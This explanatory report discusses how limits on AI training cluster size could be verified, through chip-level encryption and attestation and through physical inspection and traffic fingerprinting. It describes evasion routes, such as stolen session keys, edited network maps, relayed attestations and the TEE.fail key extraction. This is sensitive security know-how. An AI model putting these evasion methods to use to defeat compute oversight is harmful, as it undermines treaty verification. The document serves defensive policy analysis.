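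If sixteen chips all send data to one another, they create sixteen session keys and send 240 encrypted copies of them. With 10,000 chips, they send almost 100 million copies. Petrie and Aarne expect this could become a significant burden if every chip in a very large cluster communicates directly with every other. Training usually needs far fewer pairs of chips to communicate, and the operator can leave the other pairs out of the graph.

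The seven steps are missing a signature and a firmware check. Anyone who knows B's public key can encrypt a session key and send it to B, so B can't tell from the encryption alone that the message in step 5 came from A. A would also have to sign that message with its device key. The two chips should first check each other's firmware with an attestation.

The other is the limit itself. Each guarantee processor would have to add up the speeds of all the devices connected to it in the declared graph, whether directly or through other devices, and stop if the total exceeds the limit. Its own list from step 2 is not enough, because in a ring of 10,000 chips, each chip's list contains only one device.

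### One sending key for many receivers

Each chip in this design uses a single session key for everything it sends, because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. With a single key, the chip encrypts that data once, rather than once for each receiver as separate keys would require.

The drawback is that every receiver holds the sender's key. An attacker who breaks into one of sixteen fully connected chips also gets the keys of the other fifteen. Petrie and Aarne point out that the attacker could then read everything those chips send and forge messages from them, since AES-GCM uses the same key to write and read messages.

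This is especially serious for a limit on cluster size because the attacker could copy the stolen keys to any number of chips outside the cluster, which could then read the members' traffic and send data in their names. If each pair of chips had separate keys, the attacker could still pass data through the compromised chip, but only as fast as that chip's links allow. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a few compromised devices could act as a bridge between clusters.

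Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip could occasionally use its device key to sign a fingerprint of the data it has recently sent. No other chip has this key, so a forger could not produce the signature. The chips would have to allow for packets the network accidentally loses. The signatures would not stop an attacker from reading the traffic.

Changing the keys often would limit how long a stolen one stays useful. *Memo* (2024), a short outline of the FlexHEG idea, suggests that guarantee processors could authenticate data from one another with continuous group key agreement, in which a group shares a key and replaces it whenever a member joins or leaves. This prevents a chip that has left the group from reading new messages, but does not stop a compromised chip that is still a member.

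### Asking an authority or using a local table

The choice in step 3 determines how much outsiders learn about the cluster and whom the owner and the regulator have to trust.

If an external authority approves the connections, each guarantee processor sends it the IDs of the chips it needs to connect to. The authority replies with their public keys and a signed approval, which may include limits on bandwidth or time. It can combine the requests to work out the layout of the whole cluster before any work starts. It learns how large each cluster is, when it forms and how it changes, but does not see the model or the training data. Petrie and Aarne think this transparency could be useful for international coordination, but a company or a state might well see it as giving an outsider a record of its AI programme.

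The owner also has to trust the authority not to refuse or delay approval without good reason. Miotti and colleagues would allow clusters of up to about 10,000 H100s. At the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of that size would be interrupted about five times a day. If even some of these interruptions required a new member, the authority would have to answer at any hour or approve spare chips in advance. The regulator has to trust that nobody steals the authority's signing key, because a thief could use it to approve a cluster of any size.

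With a local table, the chips reveal nothing to anyone outside. The guarantee processor looks up the public keys in its own memory and applies the limit itself, so the cluster can form without an outside connection. The regulator must rely on every guarantee processor to enforce the rule correctly, and will not find out if one fails.

Both sides also have to trust whoever compiled the table, which would normally be the manufacturer. Nvidia already supports a similar arrangement for checking attestations in data centres with no outside connection. A single false entry could do a lot of damage. If the table contained the public key of an ordinary computer posing as a slow AI chip, that computer could join a cluster and pass the cluster's traffic on to other chips.

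For agreements between several countries, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory could publish its own table. Anyone could then compare the tables and find a false entry by one party. The parties would also need to send out new tables when the factory produces more chips or somebody steals a device key.

*Memo* goes too far, at least for the cluster limit, in claiming that checking rules locally would remove the need for central chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. The limit relies on a table of every genuine chip's public key, which is a registry of chips, although it does not have to show who owns them or where they are. Petrie and Aarne themselves combine the technical protections with random physical inspections.

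The two versions suit clusters of different sizes. Petrie and colleagues intended their rule mainly to exempt small clusters from more demanding requirements, and the exemption would be of little use to owners who had to report every change. A local table would be enough for these clusters. Several treaty proposals would already require a licence for larger clusters, so asking an authority for approval would add less of a burden. The same chips could support both versions, with a low limit for clusters they form by themselves and a higher one for clusters with a signed approval.

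### Where the guarantee processor could sit

A guarantee processor can control only the traffic that passes through it. Petrie and Aarne call a component on the main data path an interlock. If the interlock is the only way into and out of the AI chip, the verifier does not need to know how the rest of the chip works. The interlock could sit in several places.

The guarantee processor would have the most direct access to data and be the hardest to tamper with if it were on the AI chip itself. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors for management and other tasks, and a firmware update might be able to give one of them this role. But these processors' designs are secret, so other countries would find it difficult to check them for hidden functions. A purpose-built processor on the same chip could have a public design, but the manufacturer would have to plan for it years ahead.

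The network card is easier to change. It sits between the server and the wider network, and modern cards already have programmable processors and encryption circuits. Amazon uses its own cards instead of Nvidia's in its racks of 72 chips, so the part can be replaced. Petrie and Aarne consider it the most promising place for anyone other than the chip's manufacturer to add a guarantee processor, although large cloud companies would have to replace their own networking systems at considerable cost.

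The network card has a serious limitation for counting a cluster's members because the fast links inside a server or rack bypass it. A card could treat all the chips behind it as one member and add up their speeds, but this would require a reliable count of those chips. If the owner managed to connect more chips through the fast links, the card's traffic would not directly reveal them.

A guarantee processor in a switch could cover many chips at once, but the owner could unplug a chip from that switch and connect it to an ordinary one. Petrie and colleagues mention putting the mechanism in switches, with a secure enclosure the size of a server. The enclosure would have to contain both the chips and the switch, so that nobody could reach the cables between them.

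If the guarantee processor is on a separate chip, wherever that chip sits, someone could divert AI chips before the factory adds it. Petrie and colleagues note that the manufacturer could guard against this by cryptographically pairing each AI chip with one guarantee processor, so that the AI chip would not run without it.

### Switches that do arithmetic

Most switches only forward data, so they need to read each packet's address but not its contents. AES-GCM can leave the address readable while protecting it against changes. These switches can therefore stay outside the cluster, and the owner can use any model of switch.

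Some switches also compute. Nvidia's SHARP technology, for example, lets switches add up the updates from many chips as the data passes through, so each chip receives one sum instead of a separate set of updates from every other chip. A switch can't do this directly with updates encrypted using AES-GCM, because adding two encrypted messages does not produce the encrypted sum of their contents, so it has to decrypt the updates, add them and encrypt the result.

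Such a switch therefore needs the session keys of the chips that send data to it, and Petrie and Aarne would make it a member of the cluster with the same protection as the chips. Holding so many keys makes it a valuable target. The regulator would also have to decide whether the switch's arithmetic counts towards the cluster's capacity. Operators could avoid both problems by switching the feature off, but their clusters would then combine updates more slowly.

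### What encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne count operations to estimate how much computing power AES-GCM encryption uses. AES with a 256-bit key processes the data in 14 rounds of roughly four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. The part of AES-GCM that detects changes adds about half as many again, for a total of about 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers. Encryption therefore uses a share of the chip's computing power equal to the bandwidth times 75, divided by 1.98 × 10¹⁵.

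| Traffic to encrypt | Bandwidth | Operations per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, the fast links between chips | 900 GB/s | 6.75 × 10¹³ | about 3% |
| PCIe, the connection to the CPU and network card | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10¹² | about 0.5% |
| The chip's own memory | 3,000 GB/s | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | about 11% |

The report's printed formula for PCIe mistakenly uses the memory bandwidth, 3,000 GB/s, which would give 11%. The stated result of 0.5% is correct for 128 GB/s.

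Petrie and colleagues had earlier also estimated about 3% for NVLink, but with 60 operations per byte and no protection against changes. These order-of-magnitude estimates are a rough guide to how much extra energy and space dedicated encryption circuits would need. They don't mean that training would become 3% slower, because a manufacturer would probably add such circuits and leave the ones for matrix arithmetic alone.

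As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne put the tolerable increase in total cost at 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it and 20% if there is high-level support. By those figures, the 3% increase from encrypting all NVLink traffic would be too expensive as a voluntary feature but affordable as a legal requirement.

A larger secure enclosure would reduce the overhead of encryption. If eight chips and the links between them share one enclosure, only the traffic that leaves it needs encryption. For an H100's network port, at 100 GB/s, that overhead would be about 0.4%. But one faulty chip may force the operator to open or discard the whole enclosure.

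The delay can be small too. AES-GCM combines the data with a stream of random-looking bits generated from the key and a counter. The circuit can prepare this stream before the data arrives, so the encryption itself adds almost no delay. But the circuit must never use the same counter value twice with one key, because an attacker could then work out secret information. Someone could reset the counter by cutting the power, so the guarantee processor should create a new session key after every restart.

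Part of the necessary hardware is already on sale. The H100 has hardware that encrypts PCIe traffic, though it adds some delay, and some network cards can encrypt up to 800 gigabits per second. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that Nvidia had suggested NVLink encryption might be possible on its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, but had published no details. Customers who want to keep their models secret on rented chips also need this encryption, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to add it.

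### Checking only some of the traffic

If full encryption adds too much overhead, the chips can check a random sample of the data instead. In a version Petrie and Aarne describe, the sender and receiver first agree on a secret key and a secret random number. The random number determines which blocks of data, perhaps one in a hundred, carry a genuine authentication code. The other blocks carry a fake code that looks the same to an outsider. The receiver then checks a random selection of the genuine codes.

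If only one block in a hundred has a genuine code, the sender does about a hundredth of the cryptographic work. The encryption circuit should still run all the time, because an attacker who could measure its activity would learn which blocks have genuine codes. If the receiver finds a wrong code, it slows the connection down after an unpredictable delay, so that the attacker cannot easily find out which change the receiver detected.

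How well this works depends on how much an attacker needs to change. If one block in a hundred has a genuine code and the receiver checks half of those, each altered block has a 1 in 200 chance of being caught. An attacker who alters ten blocks has about a 95% chance of going undetected, while one who alters a thousand has less than a 1% chance.

For a limit on cluster size, these odds are better than they may seem, because an outside chip has to insert large amounts of data to contribute to a training run. If it inserts 140 gigabytes of updates in one-megabyte blocks, it has to insert 140,000 blocks, and the receiver is practically certain to notice. The outside chip could still read everything the members send, because this method does not encrypt the data, but it could not return its results.

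Small changes are more dangerous when they affect the member list or a count of operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating important blocks, such as those carrying operation counts, but they warn that partial checks make it much harder to establish how secure the system is. Since encrypting everything would probably add only a few per cent of overhead, sampling makes most sense for older chips that lack the circuits for full encryption.

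### How much of this exists

Petrie and colleagues mentioned an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, but did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. *Memo* set a goal of having compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. By April 2025, a FlexHEG prototype measured a chip's power use in detail, which is useful for monitoring, but it did not form encrypted clusters.

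Ammann and Dalrymple, two of the researchers behind the 2024 proposal, later estimated that a serious attempt would take three years and about $30 million in funding. Their paper, *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, proposes a programme that would end with a mature prototype that works in a realistic environment. Chip manufacturers would then have to turn the prototype into a product.

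Petrie and Aarne think that a version added to existing hardware could be in use within two to four years if integration is straightforward. Building the guarantee processor into new chips would take longer. They estimate one to four years to add it to all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for training the most advanced models. Until then, an owner could avoid the limit by building a large cluster from older chips.

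## Checking the cluster from outside the chips

Pods and adjustable limits work only if the chips report their neighbours correctly and enforce the rules in their firmware. Inspectors could instead count the chips, trace the cables and put instruments on every link that leaves the building. The case for this is strongest between hostile states, because the result doesn't depend on what the chips report.

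### Why rival states might not rely on chips

If the United States and China agreed on a capacity limit, China would have to trust that an American company's chips, in American data centres, block every connection beyond the limit. The company could have built in a secret exception, perhaps on its government's orders. The United States would have the same worry about Huawei's chips.

Even if the design is published, a finished chip may differ from it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. A laboratory can take apart a sample of chips, but not the ones that stay in service. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey of possible sabotage, including altering the impurities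 that make transistors work and swapping the piece of silicon inside the package, neither of which anyone can patch once the chip is in use.

New chips would also leave the old ones uncovered. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of the cost of replacing them: 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would come to $120 billion. Inspection works on the chips that states already own, whoever made them, and it may also be faster. Harack and colleagues expect that a new security feature in AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power, while separate devices might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and deploy. The estimate for separate devices is optimistic, because the same report says that rules on data-centre computations cannot be verified today but could be after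 five years of serious work.

Rival states may not need to trust the chips either. A chip that works with others has to exchange data with them, normally through cables that inspectors can find. Inspectors can monitor those cables with instruments much simpler than an AI chip. Some, such as a glass component that splits a beam of light in two, need no processor. Others could be made on older production lines that both sides supervise. If a task needs a processor, each side can bring its own and compare the results.

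Inspectors also have an advantage in deterring cheating, because a state that wants to stay in the treaty has to get past every check. But an owner who expels the inspectors can wire the chips together however it likes, whereas a pod would still block outside connections until somebody broke its protection.

### How inspectors would establish membership

Baker and colleagues describe most of the necessary checks, though mainly as ways to verify what large clusters compute. To see how the checks could work together for a capacity limit, suppose an owner declares 256 H100s in 32 servers, all in one hall.

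1. The owner declares the number and model of the chips, the layout of the hall, its power supply and every cable that leaves it.
2. Inspectors compare the hall with its plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this at nuclear sites, partly through visits during construction, to make sure that there are no hidden rooms or pipes.
3. They open the servers, count the chips and record an identifier on each one that is hard to copy. They then compare the identifiers with the records of the manufacturer and any earlier owners.
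4. They trace the cables to find out which servers and switches have fast links to one another.
5. They seal unused ports and put an instrument on every link that leaves the hall.
6. They meter the hall's power supply and compare the reading with what the declared hardware should draw.
7. They leave cameras that reveal tampering and return without warning, since the owner could otherwise change the wiring as soon as they left.

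At larger sites, inspectors can count the chips by sampling. If one server in a hundred contains something other than what the owner declared, inspectors who open 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The sample needed hardly depends on the size of the site, so a sample adequate for 5,000 servers is also adequate for 50,000.

Sampling does not work for cables, because a single fast cable is enough to join two clusters. A network that lets 101,000 chips communicate at full speed through three levels of switches needs roughly 300,000 cables. If one of them leads to another cluster, a random sample of 300 has a 0.1% chance of including it. Tracing all 300,000 at one minute each would take 5,000 hours, or about 16 eight-hour days for a team of 40. The 256-chip cluster, with two levels of switches, has about 512 cables, which two inspectors could trace in half a day.

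Inspectors can avoid most of this work by treating all the chips in the hall as one cluster, much as Scher and colleagues' same-building rule does, and tracing only the cables that enter or leave the hall. The hall then serves the same purpose as a pod, but relies on walls and inspectors instead of firmware. An owner who wanted four 256-chip clusters in one hall to count separately would need to put each in its own locked cage with its own monitored links.

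Inspectors can check the chip count against the power reading. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, the 256 chips should draw around 260 kilowatts. If the meter shows 400 kilowatts, the inspectors should look for more equipment. They would not notice small additions to a large site, since sixteen extra chips among 10,000 would raise the reading by only 0.16%. Estimating the chips' computing speed from their power draw is harder still.

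All of these checks apply to a cluster that the owner has declared. Even a perfect measurement of one hall doesn't tell inspectors whether there is a second, undeclared one.

### Instruments on the links

A network tap is an instrument that copies or measures the traffic on a link. Baker and colleagues consider taps very difficult to fit between individual chips, where the links carry terabytes per second, use proprietary technology and are sometimes in the same package as the chip. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes per second and follow more open standards, but a tap that stored all their traffic would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds.

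A capacity limit makes this easier because inspectors need to check only the links that cross the boundary, and mainly need to know how much data passes through them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that owners could add to existing hardware. These would detect tampering and report their readings remotely, but they could not reveal anything about the computation. That is a serious limitation for most treaty rules, but it matters much less for a cap on cluster size, and the owner may even see it as an advantage.

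The cheapest instrument might be a slow network port. The Bureau of Industry and Security suggested a limit of 1 gigabyte per second for traffic leaving a fixed set of chips, and an ordinary 10-gigabit port carries at most 1.25 gigabytes per second. If all traffic between the hall and the outside has to go through one such port, inspectors mainly need to check that nobody has replaced it or added another.

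The bureau's limit would still leave plenty of bandwidth for serving customers. Cankaya and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second and that each token takes about 200 bytes to send out of the building, including packaging. At that rate, 256 GPUs send out 0.1 gigabytes per second, a tenth of the limit.

Any instrument in somebody else's data centre could also be used to spy. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published design. The owner could scan each device, take a random sample apart and physically restrict what the devices can transmit. The inspecting state could buy its devices from suppliers it trusts, put them in cases that show tampering and regularly examine some of them. None of this is easy, but the devices are much simpler than an AI chip, and the two sides could design them for security from the start.

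### Fingerprinting all traffic

A port's speed limits how much data leaves a hall but does not show what the data is. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that would let inspectors check the content later without giving them a copy. The design uses 32-byte hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a piece of data, and in practice nobody can work backwards from the number to the data or find different data with the same hash.

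The gateway would sit on the links between the data centre and the outside world, and handle traffic as follows:

1. It rewrites the parts of each message that the sender can choose freely, and sends messages out on a fixed schedule. Otherwise the owner could hide signals in them. For example, choosing connection number 5000 or 5001 conveys one bit.
2. It calculates a hash of the content, usually for a group of messages together.
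3. It sends the hash to the inspecting state through an optical fibre. A splitter on the fibre gives the owner a copy of the same signal, so the owner can check that nothing else is leaving.
4. The inspecting state stores the hashes and the times at which they arrived. The owner stores the full content.
5. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes, and the owner has to send the matching content to a secure facility. Computers there calculate the hash again, rerun the AI model on the recorded inputs and compare the outputs. The inspectors learn only the result.

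The owner and the inspecting state both contribute to the random numbers for the first step. Each commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the outcome. Each side can also watch the output through its own splitters to check that the gateway has used the right values, so the design doesn't need a processor that both sides must trust.

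A matching hash proves that this exact content crossed the boundary at the recorded time, so the owner cannot later replace it with something more innocent. Rerunning the model then gives evidence that the declared work produced the output. Neither step counts the chips, so fingerprinting complements the physical count but cannot replace it. Hidden work can be ruled out only if the verified work would have kept all the chips busy, and checking that requires knowing the cluster's capacity. An owner with twice as many chips as declared could do all the declared work and still have half the cluster free.

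But it could reveal that two clusters are working as one. Suppose the 256-chip cluster sends 140 gigabytes of updates for a 70-billion-parameter model to another cluster. It sends out about 8.8 terabytes of ordinary traffic a day at Cankaya and colleagues' rates, so the updates would make up about 1.6% of the total. If inspectors challenged 300 small pieces of that day's traffic at random, they would have about a 99% chance of finding part of the updates. This holds only if the facility can recognise updates, which should not be difficult when the owner has declared that the cluster only answers customers' questions.

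The storage needs are large but affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate them for 100,000 GPUs running at full speed, with each token hashed separately. The table shows their figures scaled down to 256 GPUs.

| | 100,000 GPUs | 256 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic | 40 GB/s | 0.1 GB/s |
| Hashes per year, stored by the inspecting state | 200 petabytes | 0.5 petabytes |
| Content per year, stored by the owner | 1,260 petabytes | 3.2 petabytes |
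| Drives for the content | €22.5 million | about €58,000 |

Hashing a hundred messages at a time would cut the volume of hashes a hundredfold. It would also protect the owner's secrets. If each hash covered a single token, the inspecting state could calculate the hashes of all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and look up what the model had written.

Some information can still get out. When the facility reruns a model, rounding differences may slightly change the outputs, so the check has to tolerate small deviations. An owner could use these deviations to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 GPUs at full speed, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This leak is serious if the purpose is to protect or control models, but it hardly matters for a limit on cluster size. At the same rate per GPU, a 256-chip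 cluster could leak only about 6 kilobytes per second, and would need more than eight months to send those 140 gigabytes of updates once.

The design is weaker for incoming data because it does not limit what the owner can hide in prompts, images and other files that enter the data centre, though the gateway does record a hash of everything. The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway. A radio transmitter or a signal on the power line would bypass it, and Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to develop the monitoring that would prevent this.

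So far the gateway exists only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A single 100-gigabit link is about 2,600 times faster. The finished device should be much faster than the simulation because it would use reprogrammable chips instead of ordinary software, and other researchers have already built equipment that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one such chip, costing about $4,000, could hash 410 gigabits per second using 13% of its circuits, enough for all the outgoing text in their 100,000-GPU example. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody has tested whether a skilled attacker could get data past the gateway.

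### Maps from the owner's own software

Data-centre operators already have software that maps their networks. In InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters, a program called the subnet manager finds every switch and network card, gives each one an address and calculates the routes between them. In Ethernet networks, switches and servers can send identifying messages to their direct neighbours, and other programs combine this information into a map. Nvidia's tools also list the fast links between the GPUs in a server.

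These maps are normally accurate, because the network would not work properly without them. They cost nothing extra and update within minutes, so they can track changes in the months between inspections. A company acting in good faith could give a regulator such a map of its cluster the same day.

But the operator controls the software and can edit the map before handing it over. It could also mislead inspectors without editing the map, by dividing a large cluster into two networks, each with its own subnet manager, and connecting a few servers to both through separate network cards. Those servers would pass data between the networks, but each manager's map would show only half of the cluster. Inspectors could bring their own computer to map the network, but the replies to its queries would still come from firmware in the owner's equipment.

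The map is therefore best treated as part of the owner's declaration. It saves inspectors a lot of work, because checking that a cable runs from switch 7 to server 31 is quicker than finding out where it goes. They can also test the map by unplugging a cable. If the matching link doesn't disappear from the map, the map is wrong. But these tests cannot reveal a network that is missing from the map, so the inspectors still have to check the boundary themselves.

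### What states would have to accept

Inspection requires a state to let foreigners into some of its most valuable buildings. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where representatives of the host country accompany inspectors at all times. Escorts can help prevent inspectors from stealing a drive, but they can't hide where the building is or how much equipment it contains. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic information about location and computing capacity could reveal other strategic secrets. This is a particular problem for an agreement that limits computing capacity, because inspectors have to measure that capacity to verify compliance.

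Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors see less of it. They also raise the possibility of putting data centres in shipping containers. Inspectors could check a container and install the instruments before the owner moved it to a secret location. A sealed container with a known number of chips and a monitored port would be much like a pod, if the seal and the instruments could report tampering from a place the inspectors cannot visit.

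The fingerprinting design involves rerunning AI models, which must happen in a place that both sides trust with their secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. Nobody has built one for this purpose. A treaty that only limited the size of clusters could be verified without one, because counting chips and measuring traffic does not require seeing the traffic's content.

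The number of instruments inspectors need depends on what the parties want to know. Baker and colleagues think that accounting precisely for how owners use their chips may require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. Checking a capacity limit would require them only on the external links and the power supply. Staffing is a bigger problem, because the work grows more with the number of sites than with the number of chips. Inspectors could check 10,000 H100s in one hall in a single visit, but if the same chips were in 625 separate clusters of sixteen, a team visiting one each working day would need two and a half years to see them all.

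Experts disagree widely about how much of this is realistic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that some estimate hardware verification mechanisms useful between states could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others consider this a "total impossibility".

### Whether a capacity figure is worth having

Some advocates of low-trust verification would spend little effort on measuring capacity. They argue that aggregate figures, such as the total FLOP in a training run or the share of chips that are training models, are weak evidence of whether a state is complying. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP can produce either a harmless translation model or a model that helps design weapons. If a treaty restricts what models may learn or do, inspectors need evidence about individual workloads, such as the inputs and outputs that the fingerprinting gateway records, and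 a chip count would not help them much.

This is a good argument about large clusters, where any serious treaty would probably require both kinds of evidence. But a capacity limit is meant to identify the clusters that inspectors can leave alone. Baker and colleagues restrict their methods to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. They explain that checking smaller amounts would require more precise methods and intrude on less powerful clusters, and even on consumer hardware. Someone still has to establish that a cluster is small. A university with 256 H100s would much rather let inspectors count its chips than let them sample a year of its researchers' traffic.

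Harack and colleagues' analysis is less reassuring for the university. They deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, which means rules have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. If they are right, inspectors who count 256 chips in one building learn little unless they also know what those chips exchange with other buildings.

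The value of outside inspection also depends heavily on the limit. At Aguirre's upper limit of about 101,000 H100s, each cluster is worth billions of dollars, and a permanent team of inspectors would add little to its cost. At Scher and colleagues' limit of sixteen, a yearly visit from two foreign inspectors could be a noticeable part of the cost. For clusters that small, it would be cheaper to have the chips enforce the limit themselves, if states were willing to trust the chips.

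## Whether a chip's signed statement can be trusted

Unlike inspection from outside, pods and adjustable limits depend on a secret key inside each chip. But the limits are supposed to restrain the chip's owner, who can spend years trying to extract the key.

Chipmakers sell attestation mainly for confidential computing, in which a customer runs a program on a rented machine and wants to keep the data secret from the cloud provider. The processor isolates the program in a trusted execution environment, which the provider's own software can't read, and the customer asks for an attestation before sending any data. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that the server versions of trusted execution environments rely on the data centre's operator for physical security. A limit on cluster size has to hold even when the operator is the attacker, and chipmakers did not develop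 attestation for that case.

### What hardware on sale can attest

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for its GPUs in 2023, at first with only one GPU per virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, covers a server with eight Hopper GPUs (H100s or H200s) and the four switches that link them. Nvidia said at its release that an attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches, so a customer can check all twelve devices before using the server. To improve performance, Nvidia removed encryption from NVLink, the fast links between the GPUs, but the server still encrypts data that passes between a GPU and the CPU.

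The checks are much like those chip A made on chip B in the earlier example. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the results include the driver and firmware versions, whether the chip's measurements match the reference values, and whether the report contains the right random number.

As of August 2025, Nvidia supported confidential computing only on air-cooled servers with exactly eight GPUs and four switches, according to its release notes (Nvidia, 2025). Confidential computing also did not work with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write a GPU's memory directly. Large clusters use this feature to move data quickly between servers, and the chips work well without confidential computing, so an owner who wanted to train a model across many servers had a good reason to leave it off.

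The same release supported the single-GPU mode on the H800, so some chips already in China can produce attestations, at least in principle.

In confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as ready. Nvidia's attestation software can do this, but users can also do it by hand. That option is reasonable for customers, who have no reason to skip attestation when it protects their own data, but an owner trying to exceed a limit would skip it.

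Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, supported confidential computing on only one GPU per virtual machine in August 2025, but its support has since overtaken Hopper's. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes servers in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs work together over encrypted NVLink. According to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, the links have their own encryption hardware and run at nearly full speed. One user in the discussion also reported a working system with eight GPUs.

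Nvidia permanently sets each chip's signing key during manufacture and says no software or firmware can read it. In Nvidia's own tests, confidential computing reduced a Blackwell server's output by 1% to 7.5% when the server answered requests using a 397-billion-parameter model. The tests did not cover training. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance, which is near the best of these results.

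The largest group of chips that Nvidia describes as a single protected system is a rack. In May 2026, Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin platform, which includes the 72-GPU NVL72 rack, was going into full production (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes these GPUs, the rack's 36 CPUs and the links between them as one security domain. Nvidia calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment.

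A thief with the signing key could produce the same statement, so attestation can't ensure that the system is "tamper-proof", although the May announcement also claims that it does. But a manufacturer of fixed sets of chips could build on the encrypted links if it made the encryption compulsory.

### From one rack to a whole cluster

Miotti and colleagues' treaty would allow clusters of up to about 10,100 H100s, which fill 1,263 servers with eight GPUs each. A regulator could collect a valid attestation from every server and still not know which ones are connected by network cables.

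Nvidia is working on larger systems. At a conference in June 2026, two of its engineers discussed a version of confidential computing that covers several machines, and how hard it is to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system (Nertney and Gilson, 2026). The open problems they listed include inconsistent implementations, gaps in the standards and the difficulty of binding separate components together. Without such binding, an attacker can relay a challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere and pass off its answer as coming from the chip under test.

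A draft standard at the IETF, which develops internet standards, binds components together on a small scale. It defines a joint attestation result for one Intel-based virtual machine and one or more Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Google Cloud offers selected customers sealed machines with TPUs or GPUs, and these machines can be in several regions. Each machine attests to its own firmware and workload, and a customer can require proof of attestation when one workload sends encrypted data to another. This could cover a very large cluster, but Google operates the machines, makes the TPUs and runs the service that checks the attestations.

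In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne described the existing technologies as a patchwork. Extending them to an entire data centre would require research on attestation protocols and physical security. It would also require precise standards, since governments can't mandate or negotiate over something nobody has specified.

Researchers at Huawei and ETH Zurich had already designed a system that spans racks. *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, ACSAC security conference, 2024) describes a security controller, a separate device that attests to accelerators with no attestation hardware of their own. The controller also controls who can use these accelerators and filters their traffic. Newer accelerators attest for themselves and can communicate without going through the controller.

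Dhar and colleagues reported that their design could support up to 2,236 AI chips running an image-recognition model at the same time. In tests that also included databases and file storage, it reduced performance by 1.5–5% on average. The controller's circuit would take up less than half a square millimetre. These figures are encouraging, but thousands of chips that each recognise images put less strain on the network than one large training run.

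The design also makes some generous assumptions. Dhar and colleagues trust the manufacturers of the newer accelerators and assume that an up-to-date list of revoked devices is available. They keep the older accelerators inside a secure physical perimeter, because an attacker could otherwise connect them directly and bypass the controller. To verify a limit on cluster size, someone other than the owner would have to guard that perimeter.

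### What researchers have forged

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on trusted execution environments within a few weeks of each other. Battering RAM and WireTap targeted servers with older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail was the first to work on servers with DDR5 (The Hacker News, 2025).

TEE.fail matters most for AI chips because it also defeated checks on Nvidia GPUs. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel server with Intel's highest trust rating, which let them sign false statements that passed as coming from genuine, protected machines. One false statement contained nonsensical measurements and still received the highest rating, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual.

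The researchers took a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own, so they did not need to extract a key from a GPU. A customer would have seen a valid attestation while the work ran on a GPU without any of the protection. Eight months later, Nertney and Gilson listed this kind of relay among the open problems.

The attack required physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, which the researchers could buy second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. According to the forum post, TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes and WireTap, which also let researchers forge attestations from Intel processors, takes under 45 minutes.

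Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist such attacks. SC Media reported that neither company plans to issue mitigations. Intel has also indicated that an update can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect this type of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Some other flaws could be exploited without physical access. In February 2025, Google disclosed that a flaw in how AMD processors checked signatures on their microcode, the lowest level of their built-in software, allowed altered microcode to load. The forum post also describes BadAML, a 2025 attack in which a server's operator can interfere with a protected virtual machine through start-up data that some attestations do not cover. Makers can often fix such flaws with an update, but an owner who wants to cheat has no reason to install it.

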